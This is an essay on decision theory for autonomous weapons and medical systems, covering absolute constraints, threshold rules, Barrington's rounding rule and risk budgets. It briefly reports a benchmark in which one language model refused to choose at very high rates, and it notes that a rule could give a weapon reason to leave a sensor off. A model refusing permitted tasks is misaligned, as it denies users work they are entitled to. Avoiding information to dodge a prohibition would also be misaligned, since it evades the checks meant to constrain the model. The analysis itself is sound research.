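# Moral constraints and risk aversion as decision rules for machines that make lethal or high-stakes choices

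## What a machine needs in order to choose under uncertainty

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and acts without a human making each decision. Examples include a self-driving car, a weapon that picks its own targets after launch, and a hospital system that adjusts a patient's drugs overnight. Such a machine almost never has all the relevant facts. It uses data such as a camera image or a blood test to compute the probability that a figure is a soldier or that a patient has an infection. Some of its judgements will be wrong, and some of those errors will kill or injure people. Its designers therefore have to decide in advance how it handles the chance of doing something forbidden and the chance of a very bad outcome.

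Under the usual rule, the machine puts a value on each possible outcome of an act, multiplies each value by its probability, and adds up the results to get the act's expected value. It then chooses the act with the highest expected value. Two families of rule depart from this procedure. Deontological rules forbid or penalise certain acts even when those acts would have the better outcome. Risk-sensitive rules give extra weight to bad outcomes. Philosophers developed both with human choosers in mind, and much work remains. Wedgwood (2023), in *Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics*, called the question of how to join decision theory to an ethics that looks beyond outcomes "seriously under-explored".

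### Acts, states, probabilities and utilities

Decision theory is the study of how to choose rationally with imperfect information. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, explains its parts with the example of a fire crew deciding whether to start a hazard-reduction burn, a fire set to make later wildfires less dangerous. An act is something the crew controls, such as starting the burn or not starting it. A state is a way the world might be, such as the wind holding steady or turning towards the town. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely a state is to be actual. An act and a state together determine an outcome, and a utility is a number that measures how strongly the chooser's reasons support that outcome.

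With two states, the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = p(S₁) × u(A in S₁) + p(S₂) × u(A in S₂)

and further states add further terms. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, works the sum for someone who might spend a year living on a boat. The boat is seaworthy with probability 0.5. A year aboard has a utility of 200 if it is seaworthy and 20 if it isn't, while staying at home has a utility of 100 either way. The boat scores 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which beats 100, so the rule favours the boat. If the probability of seaworthiness falls below 4/9 (about 0.44), the rule favours staying at home.

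The most common argument for maximising expected utility is that choosers who do so end up with more actual utility, on average and in the long run. Another argument starts from axioms of consistency, for instance that whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Anyone whose preferences obey the full set of axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility, however they actually reason. Lazar thinks neither argument can support an ethics of duty. The long-run argument lets the ends justify the means, which a duty is supposed to prevent, and a moral monster can have perfectly consistent preferences. But Lazar still uses the calculation, because any defensible choice under risk has to combine what is at stake with how likely it is, and multiplying the two is the natural place to start.

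### The standard design

Artificial intelligence adopted this theory almost unchanged. *If We Succeed* (Russell 2022) calls the result the field's "standard model", in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. Russell, a computer scientist, traces the idea from the seventeenth-century theologian Antoine Arnauld, who proposed maximising expected value, to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave it axioms in the twentieth century. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less.

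In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma looks at the same design from the moral side. Engineers first write an objective function, which scores how well things have gone. For a self-driving car, the score would cover arriving quickly, using little fuel, avoiding accidents and limiting harm in unavoidable ones, with weights for trading these off. The engineers then program or train the car to maximise the expected score. Thoma quotes Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which defines a machine as rational if it always picks the act "expected to maximize its performance measure", given what it has sensed and already knows. Thoma reads this as expected utility theory with the important addition that utility measures how far the machine has achieved its goals.

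That addition matters because it determines the machine's attitude to risk, a point that Thoma finds designers and philosophers seldom acknowledge. Many people would take a certain £100 over a 50 per cent chance of £300, even though the gamble is worth £150 on average. Expected utility theory can account for this choice if the first £100 does them more good than the next £200 would, but not if they value every pound equally and still prefer the sure thing. Thoma calls this second attitude pure risk aversion, and the standard design rules it out. A machine built this way is risk-neutral about its own objective, so it will accept any spread of results for a slightly better average.

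### Constraints

Suppose a surgeon has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save all five. Killing the healthy patient would leave four more people alive than letting the five die. If the killing has no other important effects, consequentialism (the view that outcomes alone determine which acts are right) requires it. Almost everyone recoils at this conclusion, and *Deontological Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) uses the case to introduce what consequentialism leaves out.

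A constraint is a duty not to do a certain kind of act, even when doing it would have the better outcome. Deontologists disagree about how firm constraints are. Some treat them as absolute, so that no amount of good can outweigh them. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, give the example of Roman Catholic moral theology, which has traditionally held that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person. Other deontologists allow breaking a constraint when that is the only way to avoid a catastrophe.

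An obvious objection to constraints is that if killing innocent people is so bad, the surgeon should kill one person whenever that would prevent two murders by somebody else. The usual reply appeals to agent-relative reasons, which have special force for a particular agent. Everyone has some reason to want fewer murders, but the surgeon has a further and stronger reason not to commit one. Critics find this self-regarding because it puts the surgeon's own innocence ahead of other people's lives. Lazar adopts the agent-relative account because it makes constraints easy to state in decision theory, where utilities can reflect what the chooser does as well as how many people survive.

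In an invented example, each life counts for 1 point and the surgeon loses 10 points for killing an innocent person. Killing one person to save five dying patients then scores 5 − 1 − 10 = −6, so the surgeon refuses. With twelve patients, the score is 12 − 1 − 10 = 1, and the surgeon operates. A finite penalty therefore gives a constraint that enough lives can outweigh. For an absolute constraint, the designer needs another method, and the simplest is to remove the forbidden act from the options before scoring them.

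Deontologists also think people may sometimes do less than the best, for instance by keeping a theatre ticket that a friend would enjoy slightly more. A rule that always requires the highest total is compatible with constraints but not with this freedom, so Lazar's own decision rules don't require maximising.

### What the facts allow and what the evidence allows

In *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, Smith (2011) discusses a medical case from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She can give him one of three drugs or do nothing.

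| Jill's act | What her evidence indicates | Expected value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50% complete cure (50), 50% death (−100) | −25 | 50 |
| Drug B | Certain partial cure (40) | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | 50% complete cure (50), 50% death (−100) | −25 | −100 |
| No drug | Certain permanent illness (0) | 0 | 0 |

Drug A would in fact cure John, so with all the facts in hand it is the best choice. Jill can't know that. She ought to give drug B, even though she can be certain that B is not the best of the four. (The case also shows how to read the textbook definition of rationality. Nobody could expect drug B to turn out best. It has the best expectation, which is a different thing.)

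An act is objectively permissible if it is allowed given all the facts, known or not, and subjectively permissible if it is allowed given the imperfect information available when choosing. An engineer can only build in a rule of subjective permissibility, because the machine must choose using the evidence it has. Objective permissibility still matters afterwards, when people ask whether the machine wronged someone.

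Constraints widen the gap between the two. Wedgwood discusses a case of Lazar's in which Alice can survive a lethal attack only by killing Bill and sheltering behind his body. She is almost certain that Bill ordered the attack. If he did, he has made himself liable to defensive force and killing him violates none of his rights, but if he didn't, she kills an innocent man. Wedgwood holds that if her evidence is strong but misleading, the killing is subjectively permissible but objectively impermissible, and Alice has plausibly violated Bill's rights but has an excuse. Unlike Jill, who was unsure what her drugs would do, Alice knows quite well what her act will do but is unsure whether it is of the forbidden kind.

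All this assumes that the chooser has probabilities, but sometimes it has no reliable ones. Smith imagines another doctor, Harry, who has no idea how likely the various results of two treatments are. The worst result of leaving the patient alone scores −30, against −110 and −160 for the treatments. A reliable colleague tells Harry that leaving her alone does not maximise expected value. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor might well leave her alone anyway, to avoid the risk that she loses the use of a hand. Harry would then be following the minimax rule, which picks the act whose worst result is least bad. Smith concludes only that people with too little information to use one rule need another to fall back on, not that minimax is the true theory of obligation. A machine that can only guess at the probabilities is in much the same position.

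### Two departures and four kinds of machine

A moral constraint changes what counts for or against an act, while risk aversion changes how outcomes and probabilities are combined once those considerations are settled. A designer can therefore adopt either without the other. Jackson relies on the same distinction in *Departing from consequentialism versus departing from decision theory*, in asking whether departing from consequentialism is irrational in the way that departing from the principles of probability and decision theory is.

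Unlike the surgeon's case, which involves a constraint but no uncertainty, one of Lazar's cases involves uncertainty but no constraint. A villain makes a bystander choose between flipping a coin and rolling a die. If the coin lands heads, the villain kills Alf and Betty, and if it lands tails, he kills nobody. If the die comes up even, he kills Alf, and if it comes up odd, he kills Betty. If the bystander refuses to choose, he kills everyone. The expected number of deaths is one for both the coin and the die, so a risk-neutral chooser who cares only about the number of deaths has no reason to prefer either. A risk-averse chooser rolls the die, because the worst result is one death with the die and two with the coin.

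| | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| **No constraint on killing** | Kills one patient to save five; indifferent between coin and die | Kills one patient to save five; rolls the die |
| **Constraint on killing** | Refuses to kill the patient; indifferent between coin and die | Refuses to kill the patient; rolls the die |

The top left cell is the standard design. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) describes a machine for the cell below it. This machine maximises the utility of its mission, such as getting quickly from A to B, subject to a formula in deontic logic (a formal language for obligations) that prohibits whole classes of behaviour. Moving down a row changes what a machine does. In the simulated rescues of *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026), the two designs without a duty to avoid hazards broke that norm, and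 the three designs with it never did. One of the constrained designs completed 81.3% of its assigned rescues, compared with 72.6% for a design that pursued only rescues. However, those runs also penalised crossing hazards, so the forbidden route had a disadvantage besides being forbidden.

Lazar questions how deep the division between rows and columns goes. An expected utility is a sum of probabilities multiplied by utilities, and adjusting either factor can give the same product. Any verdict reached by treating probabilities in an unusual way could therefore be reached by using different utilities. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, the best-known rule for risk aversion, adds a third factor for the chooser's attitude to risk. Lazar would rather include whatever justifies that factor in the utilities.

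This is arithmetically right, but to make a standard machine roll the die, its designer must score two deaths as more than twice as bad as one. A designer who thinks each life counts the same would then be writing a falsehood into the objective function to get the behaviour they want. It is more honest, and easier to inspect, to specify the value of lives and the degree of caution separately.

### A weapon and a medical system

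Two simple cases will test the rules. In the first, an autonomous weapon has a person in its sights who is a combatant with probability p and a civilian with probability 1 − p. It can fire or hold fire. Killing a combatant does some good, b, by preventing the harm that person would have done. Killing a civilian does harm, c. Holding fire scores 0.

In the second case, a medical system can give or withhold a harmful drug. The patient has the disease it treats with probability p. If the patient has the disease, the drug does more good than harm, for a net gain of b. If not, the drug only does harm, for a loss of c. Withholding the drug scores 0.

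The standard design applies the same rule to the drug and the weapon. Acting has an expected value of p × b − (1 − p) × c, where p is the probability that the patient has the disease or the target is a combatant, b is the good done if so, and c is the harm done if not. This value is above zero whenever p is greater than c / (b + c). If the drug's benefit is three times its possible harm, the system should give it to any patient whose chance of having the disease is above one in four, which seems like ordinary medicine. But if killing a combatant does as much good as killing a civilian does harm, the weapon should fire at anyone who is more likely than not to be a combatant, and that seems monstrous. A consequentialist can reply that c was set too low. A deontologist will suspect that the calculation leaves something out, since the civilian has a right not to be killed and gains nothing from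 the risk, whereas the patient stands to benefit from the drug and can perhaps agree to take it. Even in medicine, the duty not to harm needs careful wording. Lazar points out that "first do no harm" makes sense only as an instruction to do no harm all things considered, in light of the information the doctor ought to have.

### Why the theory matters for machines

Lazar writes mostly about human choosers, but gives one reason for developing a decision theory for deontologists that concerns machines. Engineers are already using probability theory and decision theory to build artificial agents that make important decisions. People can seldom apply a formal criterion of permissibility under pressure. A machine can process far more information, at least within a narrow domain, and its judgement won't be impaired by fear. Lazar warns that if nobody works out a deontological decision theory, future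 AI agents will all be consequentialists.

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or nothing, a gamble worth 10 on average. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 sure tokens, which is clearly risk-averse. GPT-5.6 valued it at about 9.5, which is exact risk neutrality on the study's scale. The researchers think newer models are more consistent because they increasingly just compute the expected value, and they found many of the best models surprisingly insensitive to legal or deontological constraints in the scenarios, which is close to what Lazar feared.

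Not all the models were close to risk-neutral, however. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and paid more attention to context, and its successor, Opus 5.5, refused to choose at very high rates. The others were not completely risk-neutral either. When the stakes rose from $10 to $10 million, all four frontier models in that test became more risk-averse, including GPT-5.6, which gave up about 8 per cent of the expected payoff for certainty at the higher stakes. Choosing between lotteries over tokens and dollars is also very different from deciding whether to fire, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's answers to such lotteries may not predict how it behaves when it acts as an agent.

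## Absolute prohibitions and small risks of breaking them

Deleting forbidden acts from the list of options works in the surgeon's case because the surgeon knows that taking the organs will kill the healthy patient. An autonomous weapon can usually only estimate the probability that its target is a civilian, so someone has to decide how high that probability must be before the weapon deletes "fire" from the list. Several philosophers think absolutists have no good answer to this problem, and that we should therefore reject absolute constraints.

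### The argument against absolutism

Much of the debate responds to Jackson and Smith, in *Absolutist Moral theories and Uncertainty*, which appeared in 2006. (This is Michael Smith. Holly Smith wrote about the doctors Jill and Harry.) They call a theory absolutist if it contains at least one absolute constraint. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, describes the three rules they consider for such a theory. The argument runs like this:

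1. People are often unsure whether an act is of the forbidden kind, so an absolutist theory needs a rule for these cases.
2. If the rule forbids every act with any chance of being a violation, it forbids nearly everything.
3. If the rule forbids only acts that are certain to be violations, it forbids almost nothing, and reckless acts are allowed.
4. If the rule is a threshold rule, which allows an act only when the probability of wrongdoing is below a fixed level, it can require each of two acts and yet forbid doing both.
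5. So absolutist theories have no acceptable rule for acting under uncertainty.

Premises 2 and 3 are hard to deny. As Lazar observes, people who drive to the shops for chocolate impose a small risk of serious harm on everyone they pass, so a ban on all risk of killing would forbid the trip. A ban that applied only when a violation was certain would let a weapon fire at someone who was 99 per cent likely to be a civilian.

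Premise 4 rests on a case that Tarsney retells in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A rifleman can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. Each skier might be a murderer, or might not know that anyone is below. The rifleman's moral theory requires killing a murderer to save the victims and absolutely forbids killing an innocent skier.

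Suppose the threshold rule requires 95 per cent certainty of guilt, and each skier is guilty with probability 0.96, independently of the other. Each shot meets the threshold, so the rifleman ought to shoot the skier on the left and ought to shoot the skier on the right. But the probability that both are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.92. Shooting both carries about an 8 per cent chance of killing at least one innocent person, which is over the 5 per cent limit, so the rifleman ought not to shoot both. Shooting one skier doesn't change the evidence about the other, so nothing about the first shot explains why the second should become wrong. Jackson and Smith call this an "especially implausible kind of moral dilemma".

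Repetition makes the problem much worse. If each act carries an independent risk r of killing someone innocent, the chance of at least one such death in n acts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. At 1 per cent per act, the chance is just under a 5 per cent limit after five acts and over it after six. It reaches 63 per cent after 100 acts and about 99.996 per cent after 1,000. Human soldiers and surgeons make few enough of these choices that one can perhaps ignore the cumulative risk, but a machine may make thousands of them a month.

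The conclusion doesn't strictly follow from the premises, because there might be other rules. Lee-Stronach treats it as a conjecture that Jackson and Smith never proved. He proves a limited version, for absolutist theories with a particular structure, but argues that few if any existing theories have it.

### Where a threshold could come from

Threshold rules also look arbitrary. Tarsney asks how an act could be fine with a 27 per cent chance of breaking a promise and wrong at 28 per cent. He answers by deriving a threshold from a very weak principle of rationality.

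Suppose someone has a ticket for this afternoon's big game but vaguely remembers promising to help a friend, Petunia, paint her house. The game is worth 20 and an afternoon's painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise counts as infinitely good and breaking one as infinitely bad, to represent the idea that duty outweighs any amount of pleasure. The probability that they made the promise is 0.5.

| A result at least as good as | Chance if painting | Chance if at the game |
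|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise (−∞) | 1 | 1 |
| Painting with no promise to keep (5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| The game with no promise to break (20) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keeping a promise (+∞) | 0.5 | 0 |

In every row painting does at least as well as the game, and in two rows it does better, so painting stochastically dominates the game. It's very hard to see what could justify choosing the game, since for any result it might produce, painting is at least as likely to produce one as good or better. If the probability of a promise drops to 0.49, though, the game has a 0.51 chance of a result worth at least 20 and painting has only a 0.49 chance, so painting no longer dominates. Stochastic dominance itself therefore sets the threshold at one half.

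A threshold of one half is far too lax for killing. A weapon that followed it would hold fire only when its target was at least as likely to be a civilian as a combatant. The standard design did roughly the same when killing a combatant did as much good as killing a civilian did harm. Tarsney has the same worry about a judge who is 49 per cent sure that a defendant is innocent. He presents one half as a minimum and leaves absolutists free to argue for stricter limits on other grounds. How strict a targeting limit should be is a question with its own legal and military literature. A weapon's designer needs those other grounds to answer it, but relying on them brings back the charge of arbitrariness.

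### Attempts to rescue the skier verdicts

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008. According to Lee-Stronach, they argued that duties come from the rights of individuals. Each skier has a right not to be shot without sufficient evidence, but the two skiers together are not a third person with a separate right. If shooting each skier respects that skier's right, shooting both wrongs nobody. The 92 per cent figure is correct but, on this view, has no moral significance.

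This seems right within limits, and it helps to explain why the rifleman shouldn't spare a probable murderer merely because there is another one nearby. But it depends on whom the duty is owed to. Lee-Stronach points out that a duty not to harm this particular person differs from a duty not to harm someone, whoever that turns out to be. If the duty is of the second kind, the risks add up across people.

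Lee-Stronach also gives a case in which all the risk falls on one patient, who has three life-threatening conditions that each need a separate drug. Each drug has a 4 per cent chance of harming her, and the limit is 5 per cent. Each drug is within the limit, but the chance that at least one of them harms her is about 11.5 per cent. Defenders of the reply can't answer that groups lack rights, because only one person is at risk. They have to decide whether this is one treatment or three, and he suspects that they will keep having to add commitments like this as new cases turn up.

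In a reply also from 2008, Patrick Hawley proposes first eliminating every option whose probability of violating a duty is above the threshold, then choosing among the rest, perhaps by expected utility. In the skier case, this rules out shooting both skiers but allows the rifleman to shoot one of them. That removes the contradiction, but ten people die who had just as strong a claim to rescue as the ten who live.

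The rule also fails when every complete plan is too risky. Lee-Stronach imagines thirty patients who must all be treated, each with a 0.9 chance of responding well to drug A and a 0.1 chance of being harmed by it. He sets the limit very high, so that the rule eliminates only plans with more than a 95 per cent chance of harming somebody. It still eliminates giving drug A to all thirty, because the chance that nobody is harmed is only about 4 per cent. Switching some patients to drug B raises the chance of harm, since each of them is far more likely to need A. The rule therefore eliminates every plan, although drug A is plainly the right choice for each patient.

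Tarsney prefers to say that duties apply to single choices. A combination of choices gets its moral status from its parts and has no risk limit of its own, so the rifleman may shoot both skiers. If one bullet could kill both, but the rifleman could also have shot either skier alone, Tarsney still counts two choices, carried out by a single movement. But if the only options are to kill both with one bullet or to kill neither, there is only one choice. Its risk of 8 per cent is over the limit, so the rifleman must let twenty people die. Whether the double shot is allowed therefore depends on whether two single shots were also available, which Tarsney admits is extremely counterintuitive.

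He thinks absolutists have to accept something at least this odd. Suppose someone may run a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. Then presumably a thousand people may each do the same, at different times and with different victims. If they may, one person may do it a thousand times over a lifetime. It shouldn't matter if all thousand acts happen at once, if one master button carries out all thousand decisions, or if there was only ever a single decision to press that button. Nor should it matter if the risks are linked so that exactly ten of the thousand targets are sure to be innocent, or if the person pressing the button knows the names of those ten. But that person is then knowingly killing ten innocent people to save ten thousand, which absolutism was supposed to forbid.

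An absolutist has to reject one of these steps. Tarsney would reject the move from a thousand decisions behind one button to a single decision behind the same button. Rejecting that step is especially awkward for software, because a targeting program could approve a thousand strikes in a loop or as a single batch, with the same data and the same deaths. It would be strange if whether the strikes were murder depended on which method the programmer chose.

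### Strict priority, infinite penalties and caps

Michael Huemer's objection, which Lee-Stronach also discusses, applies to every theory that gives some moral considerations lexical priority over others. Such a theory ranks acts by how well they fulfil duties, and ordinary benefits matter only when two acts tie.

Under uncertainty, two options hardly ever carry exactly the same risk of breaking a duty. If driving to work has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone and staying at home has a one-in-a-billion chance, duty alone decides the matter, and the driver always stays at home. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, quotes Shelly Kagan's description of people who must stay "huddled in the corner, not daring to move" for fear of raising the risk.

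If a machine scores a violation as infinitely bad, it must score any risk of one as infinitely bad too, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite. A one-in-a-billion risk of killing someone then gets the same score as certainly killing someone, so the machine has no reason to prefer one to the other.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach defend another approach, which keeps values finite but caps the total value of lesser goods. In Barrington's illustration, a killing scores −10 million and lesser goods can never total more than 1,000. No amount of lesser goods can then justify a risk of killing above 1 in 10,000, though enough of them can justify a smaller risk.

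Hawthorne et al. (2023) argue that caps of this sort cause many problems. Barrington describes one that arises when saving lives also has a cap, higher than the cap on money. The president of a charity will save five million lives by going to work, and can save one more by taking a car that costs an extra dollar to run. Five million lives bring the total so close to the cap that one more adds almost nothing, so on this view the president should keep the dollar.

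### Ignoring small probabilities, and the partition problem

Barrington shows that if a machine treats any sufficiently improbable state as impossible, much as people seem to do when they drive, the results depend on how finely one divides up the possibilities.

Two commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile, and both have an absolute duty not to kill civilians. Each missile has a 0.004 chance of going astray, and both commanders ignore any state with a probability below 0.003. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 people in it. This state is too probable to ignore, so he must not fire. If Doris's missile goes astray, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 people in it or one with 101. Each of these states has a probability of 0.002, so she ignores both and fires.

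A risk of any size can be split this way. A 50 per cent chance of killing someone can be divided among 200 different states at 0.25 per cent each, all of which fall below the threshold. Software could easily do this by accident. An image classifier with a single category for civilians might assign a 4 per cent chance that a figure is a civilian. A more detailed one might assign 0.2 per cent to each of twenty kinds of civilian, from farmer to medic. With a cut-off of 0.3 per cent, the weapon with the more detailed classifier would fire as though there were no chance that the figure was a civilian.

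Lowering the threshold as states are divided more finely doesn't solve the problem. Barrington adds a third commander, Morris, whose missile goes astray with a probability just under 0.003, low enough that he may fire. Someone then offers Morris a prize if the test goes well, drawn from so many different prizes that he is very unlikely to win any particular one. The threshold has to be lowered so that he doesn't ignore all the states in which he wins a prize. But it then falls below the probability of an accident, so adding the prize makes the test impermissible.

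A designer can avoid these problems by adding up the probability of wrongdoing across all states before comparing the total with the limit. But if the machine then treats any total below the limit as zero, it ignores differences among those small risks. In another of Barrington's cases, a clinician is allowed to ignore risks below 1 in 500,000 and can choose between a vaccine that kills one patient in 100 million and a bright pink version that kills one in a million. The rule wrongly leaves the clinician indifferent between them, even though the pink version is 100 times as likely to kill.

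### Rounding the expected weight of duty

Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes a rule that doesn't change the probabilities. It uses deontic weight, a number for how strongly duty counts for or against an act, separately from the value of the outcome. The machine calculates each act's expected deontic weight in the same way as an expected value, then rounds the result to the nearest multiple of some number n. It chooses the act with the best rounded result. If several acts tie, it chooses the one with the highest ordinary expected value, which it doesn't round.

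Suppose killing one innocent person has a weight of −1, killing ten has a weight of −10, and n is 0.05.

| Act | Expected deontic weight | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of killing one person | −0.01 | 0 |
| 4% chance of killing one person | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| 1% chance of killing ten people | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Certain killing of one person | −1 | −1 |

If holding fire has a weight of 0, the choice between it and the act in the top row depends on their expected value. The other acts are ruled out, however much good they would do.

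The third row shows how this rule differs from ignoring small probabilities. The two acts with a 1 per cent risk are equally likely to break the duty, but the rule treats them differently because one would break it ten times over. It treats Boris and Doris the same, because 0.004 × 100 and 0.002 × 99 + 0.002 × 101 are both 0.4. The clinician picks the safer vaccine. Both risks round to zero, but a patient's death is bad as well as a violation of duty, so the pink vaccine has the lower expected value.

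The rule also works when every option is bad. Suppose two acts each carry about a 50 per cent risk of killing someone, and the slightly riskier one would also cure a billion headaches. A rule that ignores only small probabilities requires the less risky act, however large the other's benefits. Under Barrington's rule, the two figures will almost always round to the same number, so the rule favours the act that cures the headaches. In his 2022 thesis, Barrington defended a simpler rule that filters out every act whose expected deontic weight is too low and then maximises expected value. He left open what to do when the filter removes every act, and rounding resolves this.

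Rounding still leaves a sharp threshold. With n at 0.05, a risk of 2.4 per cent rounds to zero and one of 2.6 per cent does not, so saving a million lives could justify the first risk but never the second. Barrington thinks a model of absolutism ought to have a threshold somewhere, since a rule that always let benefits justify a bit more risk would just be expected value again. This is a fair point about absolutism, but it doesn't tell a designer where to put the threshold, and Barrington says only that context determines n.

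### Ronnie's Revolver

Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill and no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and only one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is lined up to fire, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but not pulling it will lead to a great many other deaths. If an empty chamber is lined up, pulling the trigger will give Amber a small fright, and not pulling it will do nothing.

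| | Chamber 1 is loaded (0.01) | Another chamber is loaded (0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| **Pull** | Ronnie kills Amber | Amber gets a fright |
| **Don't pull** | Many people die | Nothing happens |

The expected deontic weight of pulling is −0.01, which rounds to zero, so expected value breaks the tie. If a thousand people are at risk and a fright is a thousandth as bad as a death, the expected harm from pulling is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001, equivalent to about 0.011 deaths. The expected harm from not pulling is 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 deaths, so Ronnie should pull.

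But if he knew that chamber 1 was loaded, he would have to refrain, because no number of lives saved can justify a killing that is certain. If he knew that another chamber was loaded, he should also refrain, because there would be no point in frightening Amber. Ronnie therefore violates the sure-thing principle, which holds that if you ought to do something given that E is true, and also given that E is false, then you ought to do it. Anyone who maximises expected value obeys this principle.

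Barrington replies that the violation makes sense for an absolutist. The prohibition would apply if Ronnie were certain of chamber 1, and he would lose his reason to pull if he were certain of another chamber. While he is unsure, the prohibition doesn't apply and he still has that reason. The usual argument for the principle is that people who violate it will accept a series of choices that is sure to leave them with a worse outcome than they could have had. This needn't trouble an absolutist, because absolutism sometimes requires accepting a worse outcome to keep to a duty.

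A variation from the Barrington thesis supports him. Suppose the thousand people will die if Ronnie doesn't pull and chamber 67 is loaded, rather than if he doesn't pull and chamber 1 is loaded. Pulling now seems fine to anyone who accepts a 1 per cent risk of killing at all, and every probability is unchanged. It would be odd if the number on the chamber made the difference. In the thesis, though, Barrington was less confident and found reasonably strong arguments on both sides.

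The reply works against the complaint that Ronnie loses value, but it leaves a problem that matters more for machines. Suppose Ronnie can open the cylinder and look before he decides, without losing anything by looking. If he looks, he will certainly not pull, whatever he finds, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a thousand people die. If he doesn't look, he pulls. Neither plan has a rounded weight below zero, so the choice depends on expected value, which favours not looking. A weapon built on this rule could have reason to leave a sensor switched off, because more precise information would trigger a prohibition that otherwise would not apply. This is close to the idea that a person may kill only while carefully avoiding information about the victims, which Tarsney finds extremely implausible.

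A designer could add a duty to gather more information before acting, but Holly Smith has argued that deontology can't, on its own terms, require this. Lee-Stronach disagrees and tries to show that information can have a value measured in terms of duty.

Barrington raises a case that he finds hard to defend. In it, 99 of the 100 chambers are loaded, and many people will die unless Ronnie pulls the trigger on the empty one. Pulling is forbidden, since it will almost certainly kill Amber. But Ronnie could toss six coins and pull only if they all land heads. The chance of killing her is then 0.99 × 1/64, or about 1.5 per cent, which rounds to zero when n is 0.05, so he should toss the coins if enough lives are at stake. It seems that a machine with a random number generator could turn nearly any forbidden act into a permitted gamble in the same way.

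Having the machine repeat its check immediately before acting partly fixes this. Once six heads have come up, pulling the trigger again has a 99 per cent chance of killing Amber, so a machine that rechecks then will not go through with the plan. This fails whenever the machine can hand the final step to something that doesn't check, such as a timer or a simpler weapon.

### What a running risk budget would require

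None of this deals with accumulated risk. If the rifleman rounds to the nearest 0.1, each skier's expected weight of −0.04 rounds to zero, but the pair's −0.08 rounds to −0.1, so the old conflict remains. In a footnote, Barrington considers a related worry that someone could split one certain killing into n acts, each with a 1/n chance of killing, and get permission for every one. He suggests rounding more finely once an agent has already taken some risk, so that each risky act uses up part of what is in effect a risk budget.

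Tarsney rejects the idea of a lifetime "moral risk budget" for people because it would permit one person to take a risk and forbid another in exactly the same position, merely because of what they had each done years ago. Machines keep good records of their past decisions, but setting a budget for one would require several decisions that philosophers have mostly not had to make.

The most basic problem with a risk budget is its size. Suppose a weapon may have at most a 5 per cent chance of wrongfully killing anyone over a year in which it makes 10,000 firing decisions. Spread evenly, that budget allows each decision a risk of about 1 in 195,000. To estimate risks that small, the machine needs extremely good calibration, meaning that its stated confidence closely matches how often it is right. Testers would need about 585,000 independent trials without a wrongful killing to be 95 per cent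 confident that the true rate was this low. If the machine instead uses the budget as needed, it may run out and have to refuse a well-justified act in December that it would have carried out in January.

Somebody also has to decide whether the risk budget applies to each machine or to the whole fleet. If a thousand weapons each use up a 5 per cent limit on the risk of wrongful killing, at least one will almost certainly kill someone wrongfully, so a limit per machine does little to reduce the total risk from a large fleet. An operator could also easily get around such a limit by replacing a machine that has used up its budget with a new one running the same software.

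The choice of what the budget should measure matters because copies of the same software tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a thousand machines each make one decision with a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person. If their errors are independent, the expected number of deaths is ten, and at least one is nearly certain. If they all share a single flaw, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 1 per cent chance that a thousand people do. Under a budget for the chance of at least one violation, the fleet with the shared flaw would be strongly preferred, which seems perverse. Under a budget for expected deontic weight, the two fleets count the same. This budget is also simpler to run, because expected weights can be added up whether or not the errors are linked.

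The idea that duties are owed to individuals suggests that a medical system should keep a separate total of risk for each patient. The risks of three drugs given to the same woman would then add up, as they should, and nobody would be refused a drug because the hospital had already treated a thousand other people. Separate totals would barely restrain a weapon, which rarely fires at the same person often enough for the risks to add up to much. To restrain it, its designer would have to hold that the total risk across strangers also matters, and so give up the reply that made it permissible to shoot both skiers.

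## Weighing duties by how likely they are to be broken

Most of these difficulties come from treating constraints as absolute. A designer can avoid them by giving each constraint a large but finite weight and multiplying that weight by the probability of a violation. A 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person then counts a hundredth as much as a certain killing, and two such risks count twice as much as one. Shooting both skiers scores twice what shooting one scores, so if the rifleman may shoot either, he may shoot both. Lazar builds his deontological decision theory on this kind of calculation. Because the weights are finite, however, enough good can always outweigh a constraint.

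### What Lazar keeps from decision theory

Lazar has two further objections to the usual arguments for maximising expected utility. First, if people may do less than the best on each occasion, their choices won't necessarily add up to the best results in the long run. Second, duty permits some choices that violate the consistency axioms. In a case Lazar borrows from the philosopher Frances Kamm, you may go golfing rather than save a drowning child at high risk to yourself, and you may save the child rather than keep an appointment. But you may not go golfing rather than keep the appointment. Permissions like these violate the axiom of transitivity, so the proof that consistent choosers behave like maximisers doesn't apply to people who act on them.

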